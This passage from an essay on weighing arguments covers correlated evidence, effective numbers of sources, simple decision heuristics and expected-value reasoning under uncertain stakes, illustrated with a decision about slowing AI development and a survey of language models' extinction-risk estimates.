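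One participant replied to the post that adding up arguments works when the evidence is independent and nobody has selected it. He or she thought averaging was a poor way to judge a claim, but a quick way to judge a stranger who is trying to persuade us, because it tells us something about how good their judgment is. Another participant had often given people his reasons for expecting advanced AI soon, and felt he would have been more persuasive if he had stopped after the best two. As soon as he said something dubious, people argued about that and forgot the rest. Someone else suggested that these people might not have been averaging, but simply replying to the point they had most to say about.

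Ana avoids the problem if she compiled both lists herself, since a weak reason she found isn't evidence about anyone's motives. She should score each argument on its own, so that a trivial reason can't make a good one seem worse. She can then leave out any reason with a ratio of about 1.02, because even five of them would move a claim only from 50% to 52%.

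## Correcting for arguments that share a source of error

Ana could score every argument sensibly and still get a badly wrong total if the arguments are not conditionally independent. Sinick's example is an investor deciding whether to back a start-up.

An investor may have four reasons to back a project: the sector is growing, the investor's colleagues like it, the project looks good on its merits, and impressive people are moving into the field. A bubble would explain all four, so they may not be separate reasons. It would make the sector grow, and colleagues who, like the investor, hadn't noticed the bubble would approve of the sector. The enthusiasm feeding the bubble would colour the investor's view of the project, and impressive people would join because everyone else was joining.

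Suppose, for illustration, that if the start-up is a good investment, each sign has an 80% chance of appearing, independently of the others. If it is a bad one, there is a 25% chance that the sector is in a bubble, which produces all four signs, and otherwise each sign independently has a 20% chance of appearing. Any single sign is then twice as likely if the investment is good as if it is bad. An investor who starts at 50% and multiplies four such ratios reaches 94%. But the chance of seeing all four signs together is 41% if the investment is good and 25% if it is bad, a ratio of only 1.6, so the investor should reach 62%. One sign alone would have justified 67%. The four signs together are weaker evidence than one because a good start-up often lacks at least one of them, while a bubble always produces all four.

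### Where dependence comes from

Arguments can share a source of error in at least four ways.

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A shared premise | One false assumption brings down several arguments | Three reasons for slowing AI all require somebody to use the extra time well |
| Shared data | Several people draw on the same facts, and the facts are wrong or unusual | Five reports on dangerous AI agents all rely on one incident |
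| A shared social circle | People repeat what they hear from one another | Everyone in an office has listened to the same podcast |
| One reasoner's bias | The same person judges every likelihood ratio | Someone who hopes for a pause rates every reason for it slightly too high |

The remedy depends on the kind of dependence. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) discusses a patient whose two doctors agree on a diagnosis. Their diagnoses could match because they read the same test results, trained in the same way, or talked to each other. If they read the same results, the patient should ask for a new test. If they learned the same mistaken method, a new test won't help much, and the patient needs a doctor who trained elsewhere. In the experiments the paper reviews, people failed to see how redundant two reports become when they share evidence, but seemed to allow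 better for shared backgrounds.

When people in the same social circle agree, the second opinion may add little to the first. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a student cheating in a logic exam. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. All three are good at logic, so the student should side with the majority, unless Chad copied from Beth. Barnett explains that anyone who knew about the copying could have predicted Chad's answer from Beth's. When we can predict with certainty that people will agree, their shared opinion should count only as much as one person's.

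People can share a source of error without copying each other. In another of Barnett's cases, Dawn tells a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people tell it from the chicken's strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a passing chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider either sex equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of one method.

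The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that dependent opinions often add something. If Chad checked Beth's working before he copied it, or at least made sure that she was good at logic, his agreement is some evidence that she is right. Barnett can accept this, since Chad might then have refused to copy her, so his answer was no longer certain in advance. Ana's colleagues are probably like the careful Chad. They heard the arguments for a pause from one another, but they might have rejected a really bad one.

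### The effective number of arguments

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much correlated sources are worth. Together they carry as much information as some smaller number of independent sources, which is the effective number of arguments. If *n* arguments are equally informative and the errors of every pair have the same correlation *r*, then

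effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. To see where the formula comes from, suppose *n* people estimate the height of a tower, and each estimate has variance *v* (the average square of its error). If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces the variance to *v* ÷ *n*. If the errors have correlation *r*, the shared part doesn't average out, and the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. Averaging *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent estimates would give the same variance.

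As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*. The table applies the formula to arguments with a ratio of 1.5 each, for a claim that starts at 50%.

| Correlation | Effective number of six arguments | Probability after six | Limit of the effective number | Probability at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 92% | none | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4 | 84% | 10 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 73% | 3.3 | 79% |
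| 0.5 | 1.7 | 67% | 2 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 62% | 1.25 | 62% |

With a correlation of 0.3, six arguments count as 2.4 independent arguments, so their combined ratio is 1.5^2.4, or about 2.6, instead of 11.4. Adding more arguments of the same kind could never raise the probability above 79%. A single independent argument with a ratio of 4 would raise it slightly higher. Clemen and Winkler found that such limits tend to be remarkably low.

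The calculation is exact only for equally informative numerical signals whose errors are normally distributed (follow a bell curve). Arguments about AI policy don't meet these conditions, and nobody has a long record of past cases from which to estimate *r*. The table is therefore most useful for checking how much a conclusion depends on the guessed value of *r*. If Ana thinks that *r* is between 0.1 and 0.5, six arguments should make her between 67% and 84% confident in the claim. She should still lean towards it, but no value of *r* in that range justifies 92% confidence.

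The formula is also misleading when some arguments are more closely correlated than others. Suppose three of the six arguments are the same argument in different words, and the other three are independent. There are then four distinct arguments, but the average correlation across all 15 pairs is 0.2, for which the formula gives an effective number of 3. It is better to group the arguments that belong together before calculating anything.

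### When dependence does no harm

The philosopher Lydia McGrew argues that dependence between pieces of evidence can also strengthen a case. In *Brian Blais's attempt to model dependence* (2025), she describes someone who sees an apple, wonders whether it is a hallucination, and reaches out to touch it. Sight and touch will agree if the apple is real, but he has much less reason to expect that if he is hallucinating. The two sensations depend on each other more if the apple is real, which is why their agreement is so convincing.

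The dependence that weakens a combined case is dependence between pieces of evidence if the claim is false, since a single cause, such as a bubble, can then produce all of them. McGrew's *Evidential Diversity and the Negation of H* (2016) explains the value of varied evidence in the same way, because pieces of varied evidence depend less on each other if the hypothesis is false.

She turns this into a correction factor. We divide the probability of seeing all the evidence together by the product of the separate probabilities, first assuming the claim is true and then assuming it is false. The factor is the first result divided by the second. For the lamp and the radio on one timer plug, the results are 0.6 ÷ 0.36, or 1.67, if the neighbour is in, and 0.3 ÷ 0.09, or 3.33, if she is out, so the factor is ½. Multiplying the two ratios of 2 gave 4, and half of that is 2, which is correct because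 the radio adds nothing. No correction is needed when the two results are equal. The lamp and the radio are perfectly correlated whether or not the neighbour is in, but they still need a correction, so equal correlation is not enough to make simple multiplication safe.

McGrew was replying to Brian Blais, who had criticised a calculation that she and Tim McGrew made about the testimony for Jesus's resurrection. They treated the witnesses as independent and gave most of them a ratio of about 1,000. In Blais's model, once one witness has testified, the probability that a second will do so is

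*d* + *α*(1 − *d*)

where *d* is the probability that the second would testify anyway and *α* is the degree of dependence. If the claim is false, a much smaller probability *b* replaces *d*. Suppose that *d* is 50%, *b* is 0.05% and *α* is only 1%. The second witness's ratio then falls from 1,000 to 48.

The formula is correct on a simple reading, although McGrew says that it misuses probability theory. If *α* is the chance that the second witness just repeats the first, the probability of the second testimony is *α* + (1 − *α*)*d*, which is the same expression. McGrew's better objection is that Blais uses the same *α* whether the claim is true or false and does not allow for negative dependence, in which one piece of evidence makes another less likely.

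His formula also shows that a little copying weakens very strong arguments the most. A very strong witness is valuable because false testimony of that kind is rare, and even a small chance of copying makes it much more common. Weak arguments lose much of their value only when the dependence is substantial. For a weak argument with *d* at 60% and *b* at 40%, an *α* of 1% lowers the ratio only from 1.5 to 1.49.

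Repeated evidence from one source can even be worth more than agreement between two. Pilditch and colleagues describe a result by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann about instruments that may not work. Suppose a medical test has a 10% chance of being sound, in which case it is always right, and otherwise gives a positive reading at random one time in five. Two positives from one such test have a likelihood ratio of 3.8, whereas one positive from each of two such tests has a likelihood ratio of 2.4. A broken test would rarely give two positives in a row, so the second positive is evidence that the test works. When tests are more likely to be sound, using two different ones is usually better. Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, show that more varied evidence can fail to give more support, whatever the probability that the sources are unreliable.

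### Errors that cancel

A decision usually depends on the difference between a benefit and a cost, so an error shared by both estimates can partly cancel out. In an invented example, an economist estimates the effects of a 60-day waiting period for new AI models. She puts the benefit from avoided accidents at $50 billion and the cost of delayed products at $40 billion. Each estimate has a standard error, a measure of how far off it is likely to be, of $10 billion. Both estimates depend on how capable the next models will be. If she overrates the models, she overstates both the accidents they would cause and the value of the products they would make possible.

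The variance of the difference is

variance of benefit + variance of cost − 2*r* × (error of benefit) × (error of cost)

If the errors in the two totals are independent, the net benefit of $10 billion has a standard error of $14 billion, and there is a 76% chance that the policy is worth having. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to $6 billion and the chance rises to 94%. She may therefore be right about which total is larger even if both are badly wrong.

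The cancellation is smaller if one estimate is much more sensitive to the shared error than the other. If the error pushes the estimates in opposite directions, it adds to the uncertainty in their difference instead of cancelling. For example, a campaigner for the waiting period is likely to overrate its benefits and underrate its costs. That makes the correlation negative, and at −0.8 the standard error rises to $19 billion and the chance falls to 70%. So before discounting anything, Ana should ask which way a shared error would push each estimate.

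### Do people notice the overlap?

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested whether people correct for a shared source when they know exactly how the sources overlap. Participants estimated an unknown number and earned more if they came close. Four computers, A to D, each produced a noisy but unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw computer A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, each of whom had averaged A's estimate with that of one other computer. Enke and Zimmermann compare computer A to a press agency that supplies several newspapers, each of which also has its own source.

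In one round the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best answer was their average, 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Anyone who knew the rule could recover the original numbers. For example, doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9. Someone who averaged the four reports would answer 9.9, which is too high because A's estimate of 12 is included in all of them.

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (full correction) to 1 (no correction). The median score over ten rounds was 0.68 among the 47 people with overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who saw the separate estimates. A score of 0.68 means answering about 9.2 in the round above. Tripling the rewards made almost no difference, and people didn't improve over the rounds. The mistake lowered their earnings, which averaged €10.25 for people with overlapping reports and €12.92 for the others.

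The medians don't show how much participants differed. When a statistical model sorted them into two types, about one in six corrected almost completely and the rest hardly corrected at all. Complexity seems to explain much of the failure to correct, because the median score fell to zero in a simpler version of the task. Many people can evidently do the arithmetic but don't notice the problem when they have more to keep track of.

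In an earlier version of their research, Enke and Zimmermann extended the finding to more natural settings. In one experiment, people traded an asset whose value was the unknown number, and prices were too high when the repeated estimate was high and too low when it was low. In another, people predicted German economic growth from two newspaper articles about overlapping forecasts, and they again counted the shared information twice. Someone following the debate about AI has a harder task than these participants, because nobody publishes a diagram of who got which argument from whom.

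People also overlook information that their surroundings filter out. In the experiments in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected fully for information that a selective source had withheld, but many answered as if nothing had been withheld. Even if Ana allows for the overlap between the arguments for a pause that she hears at work, she may not account for the arguments against it that never reached her office.

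### 241 models with one answer

Language models are an example of agreement among sources that learned from much the same material. On 6 November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). Each model answered five times at every reasoning setting it offered. In an earlier survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question.

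| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 4.6 | 23.0 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of even 0.5, the 241 models count as only about two independent ones. Treating all 241 as independent would mean dividing the standard deviation of 4.6 by the square root of 241, which gives a standard error of 0.3 percentage points and implies that we know the risk of extinction to within about half a point either way. The narrow spread of the estimates doesn't rule out a shared error, because an error that shifts every model equally leaves the standard deviation unchanged.

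Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models probably reflect an average of what people have written, and companies then train them to behave as the companies want. Of the models' explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The question and its published answers may also have been in the training data. The spread was narrower among models released since early March 2026 (3.4 percentage points) than among older ones (5.5 points), which could mean that newer models share more data or understand the matter better.

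Two other results don't look like simple averaging. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same best guess but a higher upper estimate. However, price is only a rough guide to capability, and neither result shows that the models worked out the risk for themselves.

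The 10% figure could still be right. Astronomers share data and methods, and they all give the correct date for the next eclipse. Agreement is stronger evidence the less likely it would have been if the answer were wrong. Astronomers who used a bad method would soon have missed an eclipse. But if the true risk from AI were 1% or 40%, models trained on the same surveys would probably still give 10%, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is close to 1. Ana should treat a dozen chatbots that all give 10% as roughly one source, and judge that source by the quality of what it draws on. For the same reason, she shouldn't extremize their average, that is, move it further from 50% on the grounds that the models draw on different information.

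The researchers' disagreement shows that they haven't all copied one number, but it doesn't prove that they are independent. They may still share an error, for example because they know the same technology and have read the same papers. To learn more about the models, Kauk suggests training some without any published estimates of the risk and checking whether their estimate is still 10%.

### Tests for dependence

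Ana can start with the map of her arguments, crossing out one premise at a time and counting how many arguments fail without it. She had five weak reasons to think that a two-year slowdown would reduce the risk and one stronger reason to think that it wouldn't, which left her 49% confident that it would. If three of the five fail without the premise that people would use the extra time well, counting those three as one argument lowers her answer to 30%. That is probably too large a correction, because each also has a premise of its own. If she guesses that the correlation among the three is 0.5, they count as 1.5 arguments and she gets 34%. She should also correct less if the shared premise is less doubtful, and very little if it is almost certainly true.

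Next, Ana can write down where she first heard each argument and where that source got it. If four of the five came from one essay, the essay's author chose them, and Ana should look for what the author left out. Arguments from the same essay can still be independent. If the essay reports two unrelated facts and Ana checks both against separate records, they count as two. Two arguments she heard from people who have never met may still share a source of error, because both may cite the same incident.

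McGrew's point about false claims suggests another exercise, which is to look for one short story in which the conclusion is false but every argument still sounds right. The investor's story could have been a single word. Ana might suppose that a slowdown would achieve nothing, and that her colleagues keep finding reasons for one because their department would run it. That would explain why she hears so many arguments, but not why AI agents attacked Hugging Face. If explaining away all the arguments takes several unrelated coincidences, like the planted fingerprints and the disguise in Swinburne's burglary, the arguments are close to independent.

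Ana's own bias is the hardest source of error to find, because she can't see it by comparing her arguments with one another. She can give the list, without her scores, to a colleague who leans the other way and ask for a ratio for each argument. If the colleague's ratios are lower than hers for some arguments and higher for others, the differences will partly cancel. If they are lower for every argument in favour of slowing down, one of the two people is biased, and Ana should work out the answer with both sets of ratios before relying on either.

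## When the single best reason is enough

Working out how far a dozen arguments overlap takes a lot of work, and for some decisions one good reason does just as well. *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart* (Todd and Gigerenzer, 2000) describes a rule for deciding whether a heart attack patient is at high risk, which uses at most three of the many measurements a hospital takes. If the patient's systolic blood pressure has been below 91, the doctor classifies him as high risk and checks nothing else. Otherwise the doctor looks at his age. A patient younger than 62.5 counts as low risk, and for anyone else the doctor also checks for an unusually fast heartbeat. This rule classified patients more accurately than some complex statistical methods.

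Sinick kept no tally of who turned out to be right, but psychologists who study rules like this one have kept score for decades.

### Three rules for choosing

Suppose a woman has to guess which of two houses sold for more. She knows some yes-or-no facts about each, such as whether it is large and whether it has a garage. Psychologists call these facts cues. A cue's validity is how often it picks the right house when the two houses differ on it. If exactly one house has a garage in each of 100 pairs of past sales, and that house sold for more in 73 of them, the garage cue has a validity of 73%.

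| Rule | How she chooses | What she must know first |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | She checks the cues in order of validity, decides by the first one that separates the houses, and ignores the rest | The order of the cues, and which way each points |
| Tallying | She counts the cues in favour of each house and picks the higher count | Which way each cue points |
| Weighted regression | She adds up the cues, using the weights that best fitted past sales | A weight for every cue |

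Take-the-best relies on one reason, and the other two rules rely on many.

### Dawes and equal weights

By the 1970s, many studies had found that regression models predict better than experts given the same information. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979) showed that a model's weights hardly have to be right for it to predict well. The table gives correlations between prediction and outcome, where 0 is worthless and 1 is perfect.

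| What they predicted | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 students in Illinois | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups of judges) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of 111 students in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the judges every time, and better than regression for both groups of students. Dawes counts the Illinois students twice, once for each group of judges, so equal weights appear to beat regression in three comparisons out of four. The Oregon judges' score also comes from only 23 of the students. Dawes and a colleague also tried random weights, keeping only the direction of each cue, and on average these predicted better than the judges too.

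Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated how severe each case was. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did.

Another of his examples has just two cues. Among 42 couples, 28 of the 30 happy ones had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy ones argued more often. In a second group of couples, the difference between the two counts predicted happiness, though neither count was a reliable guide by itself. (Anyone who wants to repeat the test should ask about happiness first. As Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recalls, one woman did the counting and decided to get a divorce.)

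Sometimes one cue is enough. When 43 loan officers tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, they were right 74% of the time on average. Predictions based only on the ratio of assets to liabilities were right 80% of the time, and only nine officers did better. Dawes seems to have chosen this ratio after seeing the results, which makes it look more accurate than if he had chosen it in advance.

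### A contest on twenty data sets

*Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) introduced take-the-best and tested it against rules that use more information. Gigerenzer and Goldstein later worked with Jean Czerlinski to compare several rules on 20 data sets, covering subjects such as German city sizes, house prices and how long mammals sleep. Todd and Gigerenzer give the average results. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

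| Rule | Cues used per choice | Correct when fitting known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Weighted regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One reason, with cues in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression was the most accurate method on the cases it had learned from, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new ones. It had overfitted, meaning that its weights partly reflected chance patterns in the sample. Take-the-best lost only four points. The contest also hurt regression by reducing every measurement to a yes or a no. With exact measurements, both methods scored 76%.

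### When the lesser reasons can't outvote the best one

Take-the-best is certain to agree with the correct weighted sum if each weight is greater than the sum of all the smaller ones:

*w*₁ > *w*₂ + *w*₃ + … + *w*ₖ

and likewise for *w*₂, *w*₃ and the rest. The first cue that separates the options then settles the choice, because all the later ones together can't make up the difference. Hogarth and Karelaia (2003), in *"Take-the-Best" and other simple strategies*, credit the proof to Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage.

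Suppose one house is large, while the other is small but has a garage, a fireplace and a new roof. If size, garage, fireplace and roof have weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, the large house scores 8 and the small one 7. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the large house scores 4 and the small one 6. Take-the-best picks the large house in both cases and tallying picks the small one, so take-the-best is right in the first case and tallying in the second.

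For independent arguments, the weights are the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, so the strongest argument decides the result if its ratio is greater than the product of all the others. Ana's list just meets this condition. Her one reason against a two-year slowdown has a ratio of 8, and her five reasons in favour multiply to 7.6. Starting from even odds, she would have reached the same conclusion from the strongest argument alone. But take-the-best doesn't measure how close the two sides are, and a sixth reason in favour with a ratio of only 1.1 would have reversed the result.

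### Redundant cues and small samples

Simple rules also do well when cues are redundant. If large houses usually have garages and fireplaces, those cues mostly repeat what the size already shows. There are then effectively few separate arguments, and the weaker cues seldom contradict the best one. Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), in *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*, compared rules in simulated choices with three cues. When one cue was much more informative than the others, take-the-best did best if the cues overlapped little, but using the best cue alone beat take-the-best if they overlapped more.

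Redundancy also makes the exact weights less important. Suppose one person weights the first of two cues twice as heavily as the second, and another person does the reverse. If the cues are uncorrelated, the two people's totals correlate at 0.80, as Dawes notes. By the same calculation, the totals correlate at 0.93 if the cues correlate at 0.5, but only at 0.50 if the cues correlate at −0.5. So people who disagree about weights will still mostly agree about the options, unless options that are strong on one cue tend to be weak on the other.

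Regression is less accurate with small samples because it has to estimate every weight from the data. Dawes reports that it needs 15 to 20 cases per cue before it does better than equal weights, and his own studies roughly fit this. Regression did better than equal weights with 78 psychiatric patients per cue, but worse with nine Illinois students per cue. It also did worse in Oregon, where there were 37 students per cue but only half of them, about 18 per cue, were used to estimate the weights.

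### How large the advantage is

On many pairs, the rules can't differ because one house is at least as good as the other on every cue, or the two look identical. When Hogarth and Karelaia re-examined the 20 data sets, they found this in about two-thirds of the choices on average. They then tried a deliberately naive rule, which picks an option that is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one, and tosses a coin if there isn't one. It was right on 68% of new cases, at most five percentage points behind the other simple rules, so those rules owe most of their success to easy pairs.

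In Hogarth and Karelaia's calculations, take-the-best is the best rule if the weights meet the condition and people also put the most important cue first. If they put another cue first, they do better to tally the cues and use take-the-best only to break ties.

Parpart, Jones and Love add a further qualification in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*. In the house-price data, take-the-best beat regression when each had 20 comparisons to learn from, but regression won when each had 100. They also proved that tallying and take-the-best are extreme cases of Bayesian learning, in which the learner starts with an assumption so strong that no amount of data can change it. Tallying in effect assumes that all cues matter equally, while take-the-best ignores any overlap between cues, however plain it is in the data. Ordinary regression is at the opposite extreme, since it starts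 with almost no assumptions and relies on the sample.

Parpart and colleagues built models between these extremes that start from the simple rule's assumption but let the data modify it. A model of this kind did best on all 20 data sets, whether it had few cases to learn from or many. The simple rules therefore seem to have won the original contest because their assumptions were roughly right, not because ignoring information is good in itself.

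### Decisions without a record

All these tasks had known answers. The houses had sold and the students had received their grades, so researchers could count how often each cue was right. A first decision about advanced AI has no past outcomes to count, so nobody can calculate whether the worry about rival states should rank above the need for more safety work.

This hurts take-the-best most, because it depends entirely on the ranking. People who disagree about a pause often disagree about which argument is strongest. Someone who follows the argument that seems strongest may do little better than the rule that took cues in random order, which came last in the contest.

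Tallying needs less knowledge, and Dawes recommended equal weights for decisions where nobody can measure the outcome. His main example is from Denver, where the police wanted to switch to a hollow-point bullet in 1974 and civil liberties groups objected that it would cause worse injuries. Both sides argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The goals were to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders, and the researchers asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on all three. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

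Equal weighting explains only part of the success. The ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost identical, so giving each full weight counted nearly the same thing twice. All but eight of the bullets were clearly inferior to some other bullet, so any set of weights would have picked one of those eight. The most useful step was probably separating what people wanted from how well each bullet provided it. People who argue about "a pause" could do the same by first agreeing on what a policy should achieve and then asking specialists to rate each version of the policy.

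AI policies involve trade-offs more often than bullets do. A longer pause, for example, allows more safety research but also delays more cures. Hogarth and Karelaia describe a simulation of choices among 21 options with six attributes. When good attributes tended to go together, equal and unequal weights gave much the same results. When attributes conflicted, equal weights worked better the more attributes they covered. Someone who judges AI policies by one attribute is therefore likely to lose more than someone who judges houses that way.

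Unlike someone who can only count arguments, Ana has some idea of how strong each one is. She could copy the intermediate models by moving her estimates partway towards one another. If she moves them halfway to their average on the log scale, her strongest ratio falls from 8 to about 4, the weak ones rise from 1.5 to about 1.7, and her answer rises from 49% to 79%. Fully equal weights would give 94%. Her conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether she can tell a strong argument from a weak one.

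That doesn't make 79% the better answer, because the researchers chose their cues before scoring any houses, whereas anyone listing arguments can split one into three and gain two votes. Ana should use the higher figures to test her original one, but only after merging duplicate arguments and allowing for shared premises.

She can be more confident that writing the weights down is better than combining the cues in her head. In the first four settings Hogarth and Karelaia simulated, a person who weighed all three cues by judgment could beat every simple rule in only one, and only if their judgments had a correlation above 0.85 with the ideal ones.

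### Fields where one argument settles the matter

Sinick wrote that outside mathematics and his own online forum, he had almost never seen highly capable people rely on one relatively strong argument. A reader replied that physicists and engineers do it too, and for good reason. A mathematician sketches a proof, writes it out carefully and asks a colleague to check it, reducing the chance of a mistake at each stage. If the proof is correct, the theorem is certain, so nobody needs a second argument. People who work this way get used to ignoring arguments that are merely suggestive.

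Checking can make one argument very strong. Suppose the first draft of an argument has a 10% chance of containing a mistake, and each independent checker catches 90% of mistakes. If one checker finds nothing, the chance of a mistake is about 1.1%, and if a second also finds nothing, it is about 0.1%. Looking for a few weak arguments as well would then be a waste of time.

Sinick answered that the best physicists use many weak arguments at least some of the time, and gave an example from mathematics. In the 1730s Leonhard Euler found that the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6 by treating an infinite series as if it were an ordinary polynomial. He couldn't justify that step, but the answer matched his numerical estimate to several decimal places, and the same method gave the right answer to a problem already solved by others. He therefore had good reason to believe the result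 before he had a rigorous proof. The reader thought physicists do collect several arguments, but each is usually strong enough to bet a year of one's career on. He contrasted this with continental drift, where one or two lines of evidence would probably not have persuaded anyone.

Relying on one argument is reasonable when other people can easily find its mistakes and its premises are either definitions or facts that someone can test. Some parts of the debate over slowing AI meet these conditions. If a treaty relied on a device that reports large training runs, engineers could test the device, and one clear failure would be reason enough not to rely on it. But no one can run a comparable test of whether rivals would carry on during an American pause. Reviewers could check every step of an argument that depends on the answer without making the answer any less uncertain.

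## Arguments with very large stakes and uncertain support

The standard way to combine how much is at stake with how likely each outcome is is to calculate expected value. We multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives, the same as saving 10 people for certain. By this method, a large enough stake can outweigh every other consideration, even if it depends on a premise that nobody can test. Both sides of the debate over slowing AI appeal to such stakes. Supporters fear human extinction, and opponents fear that humanity will permanently lose the benefits of advanced AI.

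### Karnofsky's two charities

Holden Karnofsky uses the terms "sequence thinking" and "cluster thinking" for two ways of handling these arguments. His 2014 post on GiveWell's blog gives the example of a donor choosing between Charity A, which vaccinates children against rotavirus, and Charity B, which does basic research that might help people colonise space.

A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each number in it, and accepts the result. Suppose she compares two charities by estimating how many lives each saves per dollar, counting space colonisation as equivalent to some number of lives. She halves the figure for Charity A because the evidence may be overstated, and halves it again in case the organisation is badly run. She cuts the figure for Charity B by 95% because it is so speculative, then by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts seem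 to prefer Charity A, and by another 95% because charities like A have a better record. These cuts leave a quarter of A's original figure and 1/8,000 of B's. B still wins if its original figure was more than 2,000 times A's, which it easily could be if she counts everyone who might one day live in space.

A cluster thinker uses the same facts, including the calculation, but asks which charity each one favours and limits the influence of the uncertain ones. The calculation favours B but counts for little because so much of it is guesswork. A's good results, its better organisation, the experts' opinion and the record of similar charities all favour A and are fairly reliable, so the cluster thinker chooses A. An uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an equally uncertain argument that it is ten times better. Cluster thinkers also tend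 to demand more robust support for stranger conclusions, a tendency Karnofsky calls "regression to normality". If the calculation is robust enough, both methods lead to B.

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for choosing between options. One missing step can ruin a chain of guesses, as with Hanson's estimate for cryonics. Forecasters who combine several models would suspect a coding error if one differed from the rest by a factor of ten billion. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk man on a high ledge who has thought of an argument for jumping. The man can't protect himself by adjusting his estimates, because he would do so with the same impaired judgment, so he needs a rule that no argument can override.

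However, Karnofsky prefers sequence thinking for exploring a subject, and he thinks the world needs more of it. It exposes assumptions that other people can dispute, and it can lead to conclusions that conventional wisdom would have blocked. He admits that he at first resisted several ideas he now considers extremely important, including some about global catastrophes, because they looked like naive chains of logic. Other people had examined them more thoroughly than he realised. His compromise is to make limited bets on new ideas in ways that help to test them. Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period is roughly such a bet, since its downside is small and it may show whether longer waits are workable.

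### Weighting by robustness

*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (Karnofsky, 2014) compares two bets an investor could make. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a little-known business goes public, which the investor guesses is 50% likely. Both have an expected value of $50. If only a third of the investor's past bets have paid off, he should be much more doubtful about the business, but his view of the coin should hardly change.

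To capture the difference, Karnofsky gives each model two numbers. One is *e*, its estimate of an action's value. The other is *u*, its uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the estimates it might give after someone had corrected its mistakes and added what it left out. If the uncertainties follow bell curves and the models are uncorrelated, then

combined estimate = (*e*₁/*u*₁² + *e*₂/*u*₂² + …) ÷ (1/*u*₁² + 1/*u*₂² + …)

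Each estimate is weighted in inverse proportion to its variance, which is the square of its uncertainty *u*, so doubling a model's uncertainty cuts its weight to a quarter. In a hypothetical example, a cautious model estimates an action's value at 10, with an uncertainty of 5, and a bold model gives a much higher estimate.

| Bold model's estimate | Bold model's uncertainty | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
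| 100 | 50 | 10.9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 19.8 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 1,000 |

If the bold estimate and its uncertainty both rise tenfold, the combined estimate falls slightly, but if only the bold estimate rises, its influence has no limit. The formula therefore restrains large claims only if they are also less certain. In the case of human extinction, the probability is uncertain, but the number of people who would die is known to be about eight billion.

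Karnofsky applies the same reasoning to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger in the street promises to save an astronomical number of lives, *N*, in return for $1. If *N* is large enough, even a minute chance that he is honest seems to justify paying. Karnofsky would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/*N* chance of saving *N* lives, but he wouldn't pay the stranger. People often conclude that they should pay because they feel too unsure to assign any probability below one in a million. If a charity claims that a donation will save 10⁵⁰ lives, a one-in-a-million probability gives the donation an expected value of 10⁴⁴ lives, so people who are confused about the claim end up nearly certain that the donation is worthwhile. In Karnofsky's framework, a donor should give an estimate this uncertain almost no weight and rely on what she already knows about giving money to strangers or to charities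 in general.

### The start-up example

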